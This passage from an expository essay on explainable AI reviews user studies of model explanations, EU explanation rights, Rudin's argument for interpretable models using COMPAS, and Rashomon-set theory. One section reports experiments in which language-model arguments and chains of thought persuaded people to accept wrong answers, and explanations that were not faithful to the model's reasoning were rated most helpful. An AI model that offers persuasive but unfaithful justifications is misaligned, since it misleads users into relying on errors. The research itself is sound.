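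A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the gap disappeared. In the fourth, the gap returned, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment's layout was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The effect of the warning fits this explanation, although they tested only one kind of model on one task.

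The formula did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartment after seeing from the formula that the model would overvalue bathrooms. This would have been much harder with a black box. Someone with time to study a model in advance can use its formula to find weak points, but someone who glances at it during each decision may be better off without it.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model, as regulators had hoped they would. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some predictions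 came from a systematically biased model, and half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time.

| Model's advice | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even at the top of that range the clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no model. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

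Saliency maps also added little for specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the literature, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time unaided, 87.7 per cent with the model's prediction and 88.5 per cent with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they examined, about one in six, to have a low risk of bias, and this was one of them. In another, 118 people who were not clinicians preferred counterfactual images to LIME's explanations on measures of understanding, trust and satisfaction.

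Examples of similar past cases may work better than highlighted features. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises work by Chen and colleagues, who tested both on people predicting income from census data and occupations from short biographies. Only the examples improved overall performance. On the income task, people who saw highlighted features did worse than the control group. A person can compare an applicant with two similar ones using ordinary knowledge, but needs to know something about attribution methods to interpret a list of weights.

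### Explanations written by language models

Language models can argue for an answer in fluent prose, which might help readers check it or merely persuade them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people with a high-school education problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were meant to be too hard for them. Each participant saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

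| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | n/a |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

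A different model wrote the arguments for each answer without any record of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached it. Participants rated these arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had worked, and DeepSeek-R1's actual chain of thought the least helpful. This is one of the clearest cases in the experiments of explanations that seem plausible but are not faithful to how the model reached its answer.

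Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for the arguments than for the chains of thought, which raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Two-sided arguments were the only explanations that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. With so few, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 54.2 and 46.9 per cent about three times in ten, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the advantage of two-sided arguments.

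On questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, language-model explanations did much better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports how often people agreed with the AI when it was right and reached the right answer when it was wrong:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
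|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's estimated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The formula above gives $p = 0.6$ for these numbers, so the AI was right on about 60 per cent of the questions. People who saw only its answers would have done better by accepting all of them. People who saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, because both $a$ and $r$ rose, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

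The trials may have had different results because readers could not check the explanations equally well. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an argument against the text. Palod's participants mostly could not check the physics. If this accounts for the difference, the explanations helped on the LSAT because they were good arguments about the question, whether or not they described how the AI had reached its answer.

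Palod and colleagues cite two other experiments that point to the same risk. In a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others, language-model explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources or inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others, explanations from older kinds of AI made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right.

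### How many methods researchers test on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database for papers on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The team read those and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7 per cent of the total. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, gives the number as 126 on its news page.)

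The true share is probably higher, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and a paper could report a user study without using one of the search phrases in its abstract. Smaller surveys that looked inside papers found higher shares. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated its method with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 conference papers and found that 11 per cent had done so. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine tenths of the studies, the share would be only 7 per cent.

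The problems in the 128 papers that tested explanations on people are more worrying than the percentage. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Some used only two or three experts, and many recruited students to test tools meant for pilots or doctors. Many asked participants whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, which measures plausibility at best. Of the 237 relevant papers that mentioned people in this way, 109 had not tested their explanations on anybody, sometimes because the researchers considered the method explainable by design.

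Some researchers hope to save time by using language models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tried this on the tasks used by Chen and colleagues. On the occupation task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only a little. Testing models that already answer correctly can't show whether an explanation would mislead a person who doesn't know the answer.

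### What European law requires

Most people in these experiments were users who could accept or reject a system's output. A refused applicant has no such choice, but in the European Union she has a right to an explanation. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easy to access, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of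 every computing step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

The Court also held that a company claiming its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's. The Court linked the explanation to the person's right to challenge an automated decision, so an explanation that gives her no basis for a challenge would defeat its purpose.

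Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list, which includes systems for assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding claims for public benefits. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's right mainly concerns fully automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

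Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for those on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for some others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have moved, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk. A refused applicant would therefore probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

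### Whether a post-hoc explanation could be enough

Neither law names an explanation method, but the Court's words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the model that made the decision. A global surrogate would have trouble meeting this requirement because it describes the procedure of a different model. So would a language model's account of its own decision, unless someone had checked it against the model's behaviour.

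In the earlier example, an applicant with high income and high debt scored 30 when the bank's pass mark was 50, and a correct attribution assigned zero to her debt. If the bank sent her that attribution as its explanation, she would not learn why it had refused her.

A counterfactual explanation comes closer to what the Court suggested. The bank could tell her that it would have approved the loan if her debt had been 40 per cent of the way from high to low. This is true of the model, and anyone with access can check it by running the model on the changed application. The explanation is also short and uses terms she understands.

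The bank's explanation may still leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose the model deducts 20 points from everyone in her neighbourhood, and she would have scored 50 had she lived elsewhere. The bank's statement about her debt would still be true, but she would have no reason to suspect the deduction, which might be unlawful. A regulator could require the bank to report the effect of changing each item of data separately. That would expose this deduction, but not one that applied only to people with a particular combination of age, job and address, and there would be too many combinations to test.

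Post-hoc methods could therefore probably satisfy the Court's suggestion in many individual cases, particularly if an authority checks them against the model. They are much less suited to stating the principles of an opaque model, because the bank does not know those principles either. Article 86 may be easier to satisfy in part, since the bank can describe the system's role in ordinary words, for example by saying that a loan officer saw the score and never approves anyone who scores below 50. But to give the main elements of the decision, the bank would have to know what produced the score. If its model were a short rule list, the bank could tell the applicant which rule decided her case, and she could check that rule against her file.

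## The argument for replacing opaque models instead of explaining them

Rudin argues that courts, banks and hospitals should base high-stakes decisions on models as readable as a short rule list, and stop relying on explanations of opaque ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats hers as the most prominent position in a continuing debate about the usefulness of post-hoc explanations. Her paper is a commentary and not a formal proof, but its reasoning comes down to five premises:

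1. Training selects a model for predicting well, and not for being understood.
2. A post-hoc explanation either matches the model on every input, in which case nobody needs the opaque model, or is wrong on some inputs.
3. A person affected by a decision cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in her case.
4. It is unacceptable to leave her in that position when the decision concerns her liberty, health or livelihood.
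5. For such decisions, there is usually an interpretable model that predicts as well as the opaque one.

If all five are true, developers should build the interpretable model. The conclusion depends most on the fifth, because without it the others show only that opaque models have a drawback, which developers would have to weigh against the interpretable model's worse predictions. Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, so it does not cover a program that recommends songs.

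### COMPAS and the explanation that blamed race

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compiled the scores and records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that COMPAS was biased against black people. It compared error rates for black and white defendants and fitted a linear formula to the scores, with race, age and criminal history among the inputs. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with the same age and criminal history.

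ProPublica's formula was a surrogate model, and a surrogate can use a feature that the original ignores. Suppose a secret score depends only on age, giving 9 points to defendants of 20, 4 to those of 40 and 3 to those of 60. The three groups are the same size, but 80 per cent of the 20-year-olds are black, compared with 30 per cent of the others. A straight line cannot follow the sharp drop between 20 and 40, so it gives the youngest too few points. A linear surrogate that includes race can make up part of the shortfall by adding points for being black. The best fit adds about half a point, even though the score ignores race.

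Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, looked for a sharp drop of this kind in COMPAS. According to its documentation, the score is a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. The lowest score at each age should then belong to people with no earlier record, and these scores should fall on a straight line. Instead, the line bends. In the score for violent crime, each extra year of age lowers the score by about 0.2 points up to age 22 but by only 0.025 points after 48.

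They then subtracted this effect of age and trained several kinds of model to predict the rest of the score, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the best model's typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. Rudin and colleagues concluded that, among people of the same age and criminal history, COMPAS depends only weakly on race, if at all.

Rudin and colleagues also had to reconstruct the model from the outside, without defendants' answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. One question asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and a score that relied on such answers could disadvantage black defendants without using race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the score's designers could check their hypotheses. Two teams studied the same scores and came to opposite conclusions, and outsiders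 cannot settle the matter because the model is secret.

Nobody needs to reconstruct the CORELS rule list in the first section. Anyone can see that it does not use race, and Rudin reports that its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS in Broward County. The list could still affect racial groups unequally, since age and criminal record are correlated with race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's comparison of error rates. Publishing the rule lets people argue about the one the court actually uses, though it does not tell them whether that rule is fair.

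COMPAS fits the first premise badly. Experts designed it by hand, without machine learning, and it is opaque mainly because it is secret, so the example most directly supports disclosure. Training for prediction also does not always lead to opacity. A linear model with five features is trained only to minimise error, yet it is easy to read because its form is simple. The premise is true, but it explains opacity only for models flexible enough to become too complicated to follow.

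### Whether an explanation has to be wrong

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. In *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, Guillaud (2026) quotes a blunter version by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who argues that if the explanations are always right, the system is not a black box, and if they are sometimes wrong, nobody can trust them.

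The dilemma works for surrogates, which make their own predictions. If a decision tree agrees with the bank's model on every possible application, the bank may as well use the tree. The dilemma works less well for explanations that make narrower claims. "We would have approved your loan if you had owed $1,000 less" can be exactly true of a model with millions of parameters, even though it covers only one applicant's case and could not replace the model.

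Rudin objects that counterfactual explanations may not be useful even when they are true. Several may be true at once. For example, a loan applicant might be approved if she owed $5,000 less and saved more, or if she found a job paying $500 more a week. The bank should tell her which option is easiest for her, but it does not know, and she may find out only by trying. Saliency maps can also be accurate but useless. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

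Some critics go further than Rudin and, according to the summary in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), hold that a post-hoc explanation matches the model's reasoning only by chance. That claim is too strong, because LIME fits its formula to the model's own outputs and can measure how well it fits, and anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model again.

### Useful falsehoods

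A false account can still teach people something. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which assumes that particles never interact. Real particles do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so ignoring them makes it easier to see what does matter. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. In 2022 Will Fleisher used this comparison to defend explanation methods like LIME, arguing that they simplify the model, pick out the features that made the difference and concentrate on one pattern in its behaviour.

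Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that an explanation is not faulty just because it contains falsehoods, but asks whether current explanation methods distort only what makes no difference. Her example of a bad idealisation is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled no more than five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This simplification made the model attribute too much of the pollution to farms, distorting what people wanted to know.

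She considers several tests that an explanation might have to pass. The strictest requires it to give the same output as the model for every input, which is the standard in Rudin's dilemma. Another test, which she calls elimination, examines one decision at a time. If $X$ is the set of all the features in the case and $b$ is the opaque model, then for every set $Y$ of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant,

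$$b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

In other words, removing the supposedly irrelevant features must leave the decision as it was.

The earlier attribution that gave zero points to a refused applicant's high debt can fail this test. If the zero means that debt is irrelevant, removing it should not change the decision, but with low debt she would get the loan. (If "removing" debt meant resetting it to the baseline's high level, nothing would change and the explanation would pass, so this test too depends on how the tester represents a missing feature.)

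Sullivan finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods often fail as idealisations. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box about 85 per cent of the time. She knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test. She therefore shares much of Rudin's distrust of explanations, though she rejects Rudin's reason for it.

Physicists also know where the ideal gas law breaks down and use another equation at high pressure, but a refused applicant doesn't know where the explanation in her letter fails. The defence from idealisation therefore works best for readers who know an explanation's limits, and it leads to the third premise.

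### Wrong in one case out of ten

Rudin illustrates the third premise with an explanation that agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time. The explanation is wrong the other 10 per cent of the time, so a person who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong has no reason to trust it in her own case.

People can identify some of the cases in which an explanation disagrees with the model. Suppose a bank publishes a small decision tree as a surrogate for its model, and the tree agrees with the model on 9,000 of 10,000 applications. Each of the other 1,000 applicants can put her own details through the tree and see that its answer differs from the bank's decision. If the bank refused her, she still does not know why, but she knows that the tree does not explain it.

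The more dangerous errors are among the 9,000 applications on which the tree and the model agree. In the earlier example, a lender refuses everyone from one small town. If an applicant from that town also had a low income, the tree would predict her refusal and give low income as the reason. If she found a better-paid job and applied again, the lender would still refuse her because of her town. Her case would nevertheless count as a success in the 90 per cent agreement rate. A high rate of agreement therefore does not show how many explanations are right, although a low rate proves that many are wrong.

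The bank also has its own interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) examines cases where the provider and recipient of an explanation are opponents. Because many different explanations fit the same decision, the provider can choose one that suits its interests, and no outsider could detect the choice. A bank could do this through its choice of baseline. An error rate measured by the method's inventors is weak evidence about explanations that an interested party has selected.

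A regulator with access to the model could run it on altered applications, which would make the explanation matter less. The same paper concludes that testing an explanation can at best show that it is consistent with the decision, and that in more typical cases the regulator would do better to test the decisions directly. This strengthens the case against relying on explanations in credit and criminal justice, but it also suggests an alternative to replacing opaque models, which is to give an independent body access to them. That body would still have to know what to look for, as with the small town.

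### Human reasons

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin and other critics by comparing explanations of models with the reasons people give for their own decisions. A judge who uses no software also gives reasons that may not be her real ones, like Lipton's admissions officer who cited "leadership". People do draw overconfident conclusions from unreliable explanations, but any complex judgement carries that risk, whether a person or a machine makes it. Anyone who rejected post-hoc explanations for this reason would also have to distrust experts' explanations. The paper recommends testing explanations and stating their limits, much as scientists have learned to manage their own biases while still relying on expert insight.

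The fact that judges misreport their own thinking is a good reply to someone who would reject an opaque model in favour of an unaided person solely for transparency. It is a weak reply to Rudin, because she would replace COMPAS's secret score with a published rule that everyone can read.

A judge's written reasons also serve a different purpose from a model's explanation. An appeal court can overturn a sentence if the written reasons do not justify it, without having to find out what the judge was thinking. When software attaches an attribution to a risk score, the score was not derived from the attribution, and showing that the attribution is poor does not overturn the score. The comparison would be closer if courts had to disregard any score whose explanation failed to justify it.

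### Tested reliability instead of explanation

Other critics deny the fourth premise. Sullivan mentions several authors, including Alex John London, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who would judge models by their reliability. Some of them consider explanations unnecessary. Medical practice supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because it did so reliably. A hospital could likewise test an opaque model on several thousand patients and adopt it if they did better than patients whose doctors worked without it.

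A trial measures how well a model does on average, but a person contesting a decision is asking about one case. Glenn Rodríguez was refused parole after somebody made a mistake on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only afterwards. He could point to the wrong answer but could not show that it had changed his score, because nobody outside the company could recalculate it. Evidence that COMPAS is reliable in general would not have helped him. With a rule list, he could have worked out the result from the corrected form himself.

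Such mistakes are likely when a score has as many inputs as COMPAS. If a clerk enters each of 130 answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

The rule list needs only age, sex and number of earlier offences, and the same calculation for these gives 3 per cent. Many mistakes on the longer form would not change the score much, but a prisoner who finds one cannot tell whether that one did.

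A judge also has to know what a score already includes. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current offence, and suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score covers it will leave it out of her decision. A published list of inputs would prevent that, but to work out how much a very serious offence should add to the risk, she would also need to know how the score weighs everything else.

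The reliability argument is therefore stronger in medicine than in court. A patient usually wants the treatment most likely to work, and a trial can measure that. A prisoner or a loan applicant is also entitled to challenge the decision, and so needs to know what to challenge. Even in medicine, the trial has to resemble the conditions in which doctors will use the model.

### Finding faults

Rudin also writes that an engineer with a flawed opaque model and an imperfect explanation of it has two models to troubleshoot.

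Engineers can use explanations that are often wrong because they see many of them and can check what they find. Suppose a model relies on an irrelevant detail in 5 per cent of cases, and an explanation method reveals this in only 60 per cent of those. Each explanation then has a 3 per cent chance of exposing the fault. An engineer who reads explanations for 100 different cases has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and can confirm it by removing the detail and running the model again. A person who receives a single explanation of her own case sees no others and cannot check it.

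Rudin gives the example of a neural network for reading chest X-rays. Researchers found that it was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine and nothing about the patient's lungs. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem. Sullivan also allows a lower standard for debugging, where an explanation that is probably right may be enough, but a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason for it.

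Finding no fault is weaker evidence than finding one. Even if the engineer reads 100 explanations and notices nothing wrong, the model may still rely on something the method cannot display, such as the sepia tint that LIME missed in the earlier example.

An interpretable model may still be the better tool for this work. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), Rudin describes an early project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. Her first, opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models and showed them to the power engineers, they helped her correct the models and the data. The project shows how useful a readable model is to people who know the subject, but it does not test explanation methods, since she does not mention applying one to the opaque model.

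### Whether there is a readable model to switch to

Rudin's theoretical case for the fifth premise starts from the observation that very different kinds of model, such as neural networks and collections of decision trees, often predict about equally well on the same data. This suggests that the Rashomon set, all the models whose error is close to the lowest, is large and varied. Such a set probably contains some simple models, which would be both accurate and interpretable. In the interview with Scallan, Rudin adds that noise makes this more likely. If chance plays a large part in who repays a loan, the data cannot show that a complicated model is better than a simple one.

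The argument implies that a simple model probably exists, but this is not guaranteed, and finding one may take a lot of computation and expertise. Rudin claims that the premise holds for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of convictions. She accepts that some high-stakes application might require a complete black box, but says she has not encountered one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

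Her policy proposals do not assume that the premise holds everywhere. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Under either rule, a seller would have to try building an interpretable model, and the buyer would learn how much accuracy, if any, the opaque one adds.

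The main obstacle to replacing opaque models is commercial. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but Kayser-Bril, quoted by Guillaud, says nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum to create a model that anyone may then use, and expects universities and charitable foundations to be interested in models that serve the public.

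Companies also defend secrecy on the grounds that people would cheat a model they could read. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score has become a better borrower. Her argument is strongest where people can change their score only by changing what it is meant to measure, as with a credit score based on debts and repayments. It is weaker for a spam filter, because a sender who knows which words it blocks can change the words and send the same message.

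### Models never trained to be explained

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs draw a different conclusion from the first premise. They argue that post-hoc methods share the flaw of explaining a model "never trained to make the explanation itself a valid interface" to it. An interface here is a set of named quantities that a person can read and change, where changing one has the effect its name suggests. A thermostat's dial is an interface to the heating because turning it up makes the room warmer, but a number inside a neural network that rises with the temperature is not an interface if changing it does nothing.

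This version avoids the weak point in Rudin's dilemma because it does not require an explanation to reproduce the whole model. A partial explanation can be acceptable if changing the quantities it names has the stated effect. This version also allows large models, because the remedy is to build the named quantities into the network and train it to compute its answers from them, rather than to find a rule list that does the same job.

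Their argument does not show that an ordinary network can never have a valid interface. Anthropic's researchers changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing its Texas features, although nobody had trained it to make those features available. The training gave them no reason to expect this, so they had to test each case, and success in one did not guarantee success in the next. Training a network to have an interface does not guarantee a valid one either. The network might satisfy the training objective while passing information through some other route, so its builders have to run the same kind of test.

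### Courts and credit compared with language models

For a score that predicts reoffending or the repayment of a loan, most of Rudin's argument survives the objections. An explanation can be true but incomplete, and a prisoner or loan applicant cannot tell what it leaves out. The organisation that chooses the explanation may also be her opponent. She has to be able to contest her own case, and a model's average reliability does not let her do that. Comparing an opaque score with human judges does not justify using it, because the choice is between an opaque model and a readable one. If the readable model is as accurate, these objections give no reason to keep the opaque one. If it is slightly less accurate, somebody has to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in return for the right to check a decision, which Rudin's argument does not settle.

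The fifth premise fails for general-purpose language models. No rule list can summarise a contract or write a computer program, and Rudin's claim about structured data was never meant to cover such tasks. A company that followed the argument strictly could not use these models at all. The other objections are also stronger here. A user can often check a language model's work without knowing how it was produced, by running the program or reading the contract. Developers looking for faults can examine thousands of outputs, and for them a partly faithful explanation is better than none. The proposal of Madsen and colleagues is the nearest equivalent to Rudin's for these models. Whether it works depends on how well their networks perform, which a later section examines.

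The argument also applies when someone uses a language model to make a decision that a simpler model could make. A bank that asks a language model whether to grant a loan has chosen an opaque model for a task where interpretable ones exist, and it owes the applicant the same justification as any other user of an opaque score. The bank could instead use the language model to extract the applicant's income and debts from her documents, and then apply a published rule to those figures. She could check the figures against those documents and work out the decision herself. She could not do this if the rule also included the language model's rating of how trustworthy she seemed.

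## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin's argument holds only if an interpretable model predicts as well as the opaque one, while DARPA assumed in a notional graph that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. For tables of data about people, mathematical results suggest that the gap in accuracy should often be small. In benchmarks, it is small on some tables and large on others.

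### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to ten end points (leaves). Let $\hat L(f)$ be the average error of model $f$ on the training data, and let $\hat f$ be the model in the class with the lowest error. The Rashomon set is

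$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

If the best model misclassifies 30 per cent of cases and the margin $\theta$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that misclassifies at most 31 per cent. The analyst chooses the margin, and *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 1 to 3 per cent loss in accuracy as typical. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the set.

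The larger the share of good models in a class, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. Suppose a complex class includes 500 simple models, scattered at random. If 1 per cent of the class is good, the chance that none of the 500 is good is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent. If only one model in 10,000 is good, that chance is 95 per cent.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so they also prove a version that relies on approximation. It assumes that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly, and that every good complex model has a simple model close to it. A model well inside the set of good models is then surrounded by similar models that are also good, and one of these neighbours is simple. A larger set has room for more such neighbourhoods, so it contains more simple models.

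The theorem depends mostly on the requirement that a simple model lies close by, which gets harder to meet as the number of features grows. A decision tree approximates a smooth function with constant pieces, like a staircase. With $N$ pieces and $d$ features, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving that error takes twice as many pieces with one feature, and 1,024 times as many with ten. A tree that large would still count as "simple" under the theorem, but it would be too large for a person to read.

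Analysts can rarely count the good models in a large class, so they have to rely on the indirect sign that Rudin cites, which is that very different methods do about equally well on the data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr fitted model classes of increasing complexity to 52 data sets. On every data set, the best model's training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the Rashomon ratio shrank.

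### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, asked why Rashomon ratios are often large for tables in lending, health care and criminal justice. Their answer is noise, meaning that the features do not fully determine the outcome. Whether somebody commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on whether he finds a job, which nobody knows when he is released. Their account has four steps:

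1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. A model that is wrong on a share $e$ of cases has a loss with variance $e(1-e)$, which grows as $e$ approaches one half.
2. More variable errors make the training error a poorer guide to the error on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this when testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. A larger share of the simpler class is good, so it probably contains even simpler models that are also good.

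They prove the first step for labels that flip independently with the same probability, as long as it is below one half, and for some less uniform kinds of noise. For the second, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the set $R$ of those with nearly the lowest true error $L$ satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\ \le\ \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\delta}}$$

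where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance from step 1. Noise raises $\sigma^2$ and so raises this ceiling, but a higher ceiling does not force the gap beneath it to grow. The third step depends on what analysts do. The proof of the fourth covers fully grown decision trees on yes-or-no features. It assumes that every leaf of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong, and that some of the features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves.

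When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four data sets, the trees chosen by held-out testing were shallower. On 19 data sets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the model class became more complex. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments. Their only direct proof is for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and it covers noise in the features, not in the labels.

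Noise also hides differences between models. Suppose a model has an error rate of $R$ and a random share $r$ of the labels then flips. The test counts the model as wrong if it was right and the label flipped, or if it was wrong and the label did not flip:

$$(1-R)\,r+R\,(1-r)=r+(1-2r)R$$

With $r=0.25$, an opaque model with a 5 per cent error rate appears to have a rate of 27.5 per cent, and a readable model with a 9 per cent error rate appears to have one of 29.5 per cent, so the gap shrinks from four percentage points to two. If each model is tested on its own 1,000 cases, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about two points, so the test can hardly detect the gap. Testing both models on the same 1,000 cases helps, but if their mistakes are unrelated, a standard significance test would still miss the difference more than half the time.

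An undetectable gap can still matter, since two percentage points over 100,000 decisions is 2,000 people. The gap's true size also depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded a quarter of the outcomes wrongly, the opaque model is still right about four more people in every hundred, even though the measured gap is two points. If the noise is chance in the outcomes themselves, the true gap is two points. The calculation also holds both models fixed. When the training data are noisy too, the opaque model may lose more accuracy than the readable one, because it is flexible enough to fit the noise.

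### Optimal sparse trees

How accurate readable models are depends on how developers build them. Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) suggests that Breiman believed in a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and trees from CART, a program he had helped to write in 1984. CART grows a tree one question at a time, choosing whichever question looks best at that step, and does not optimise the whole tree.

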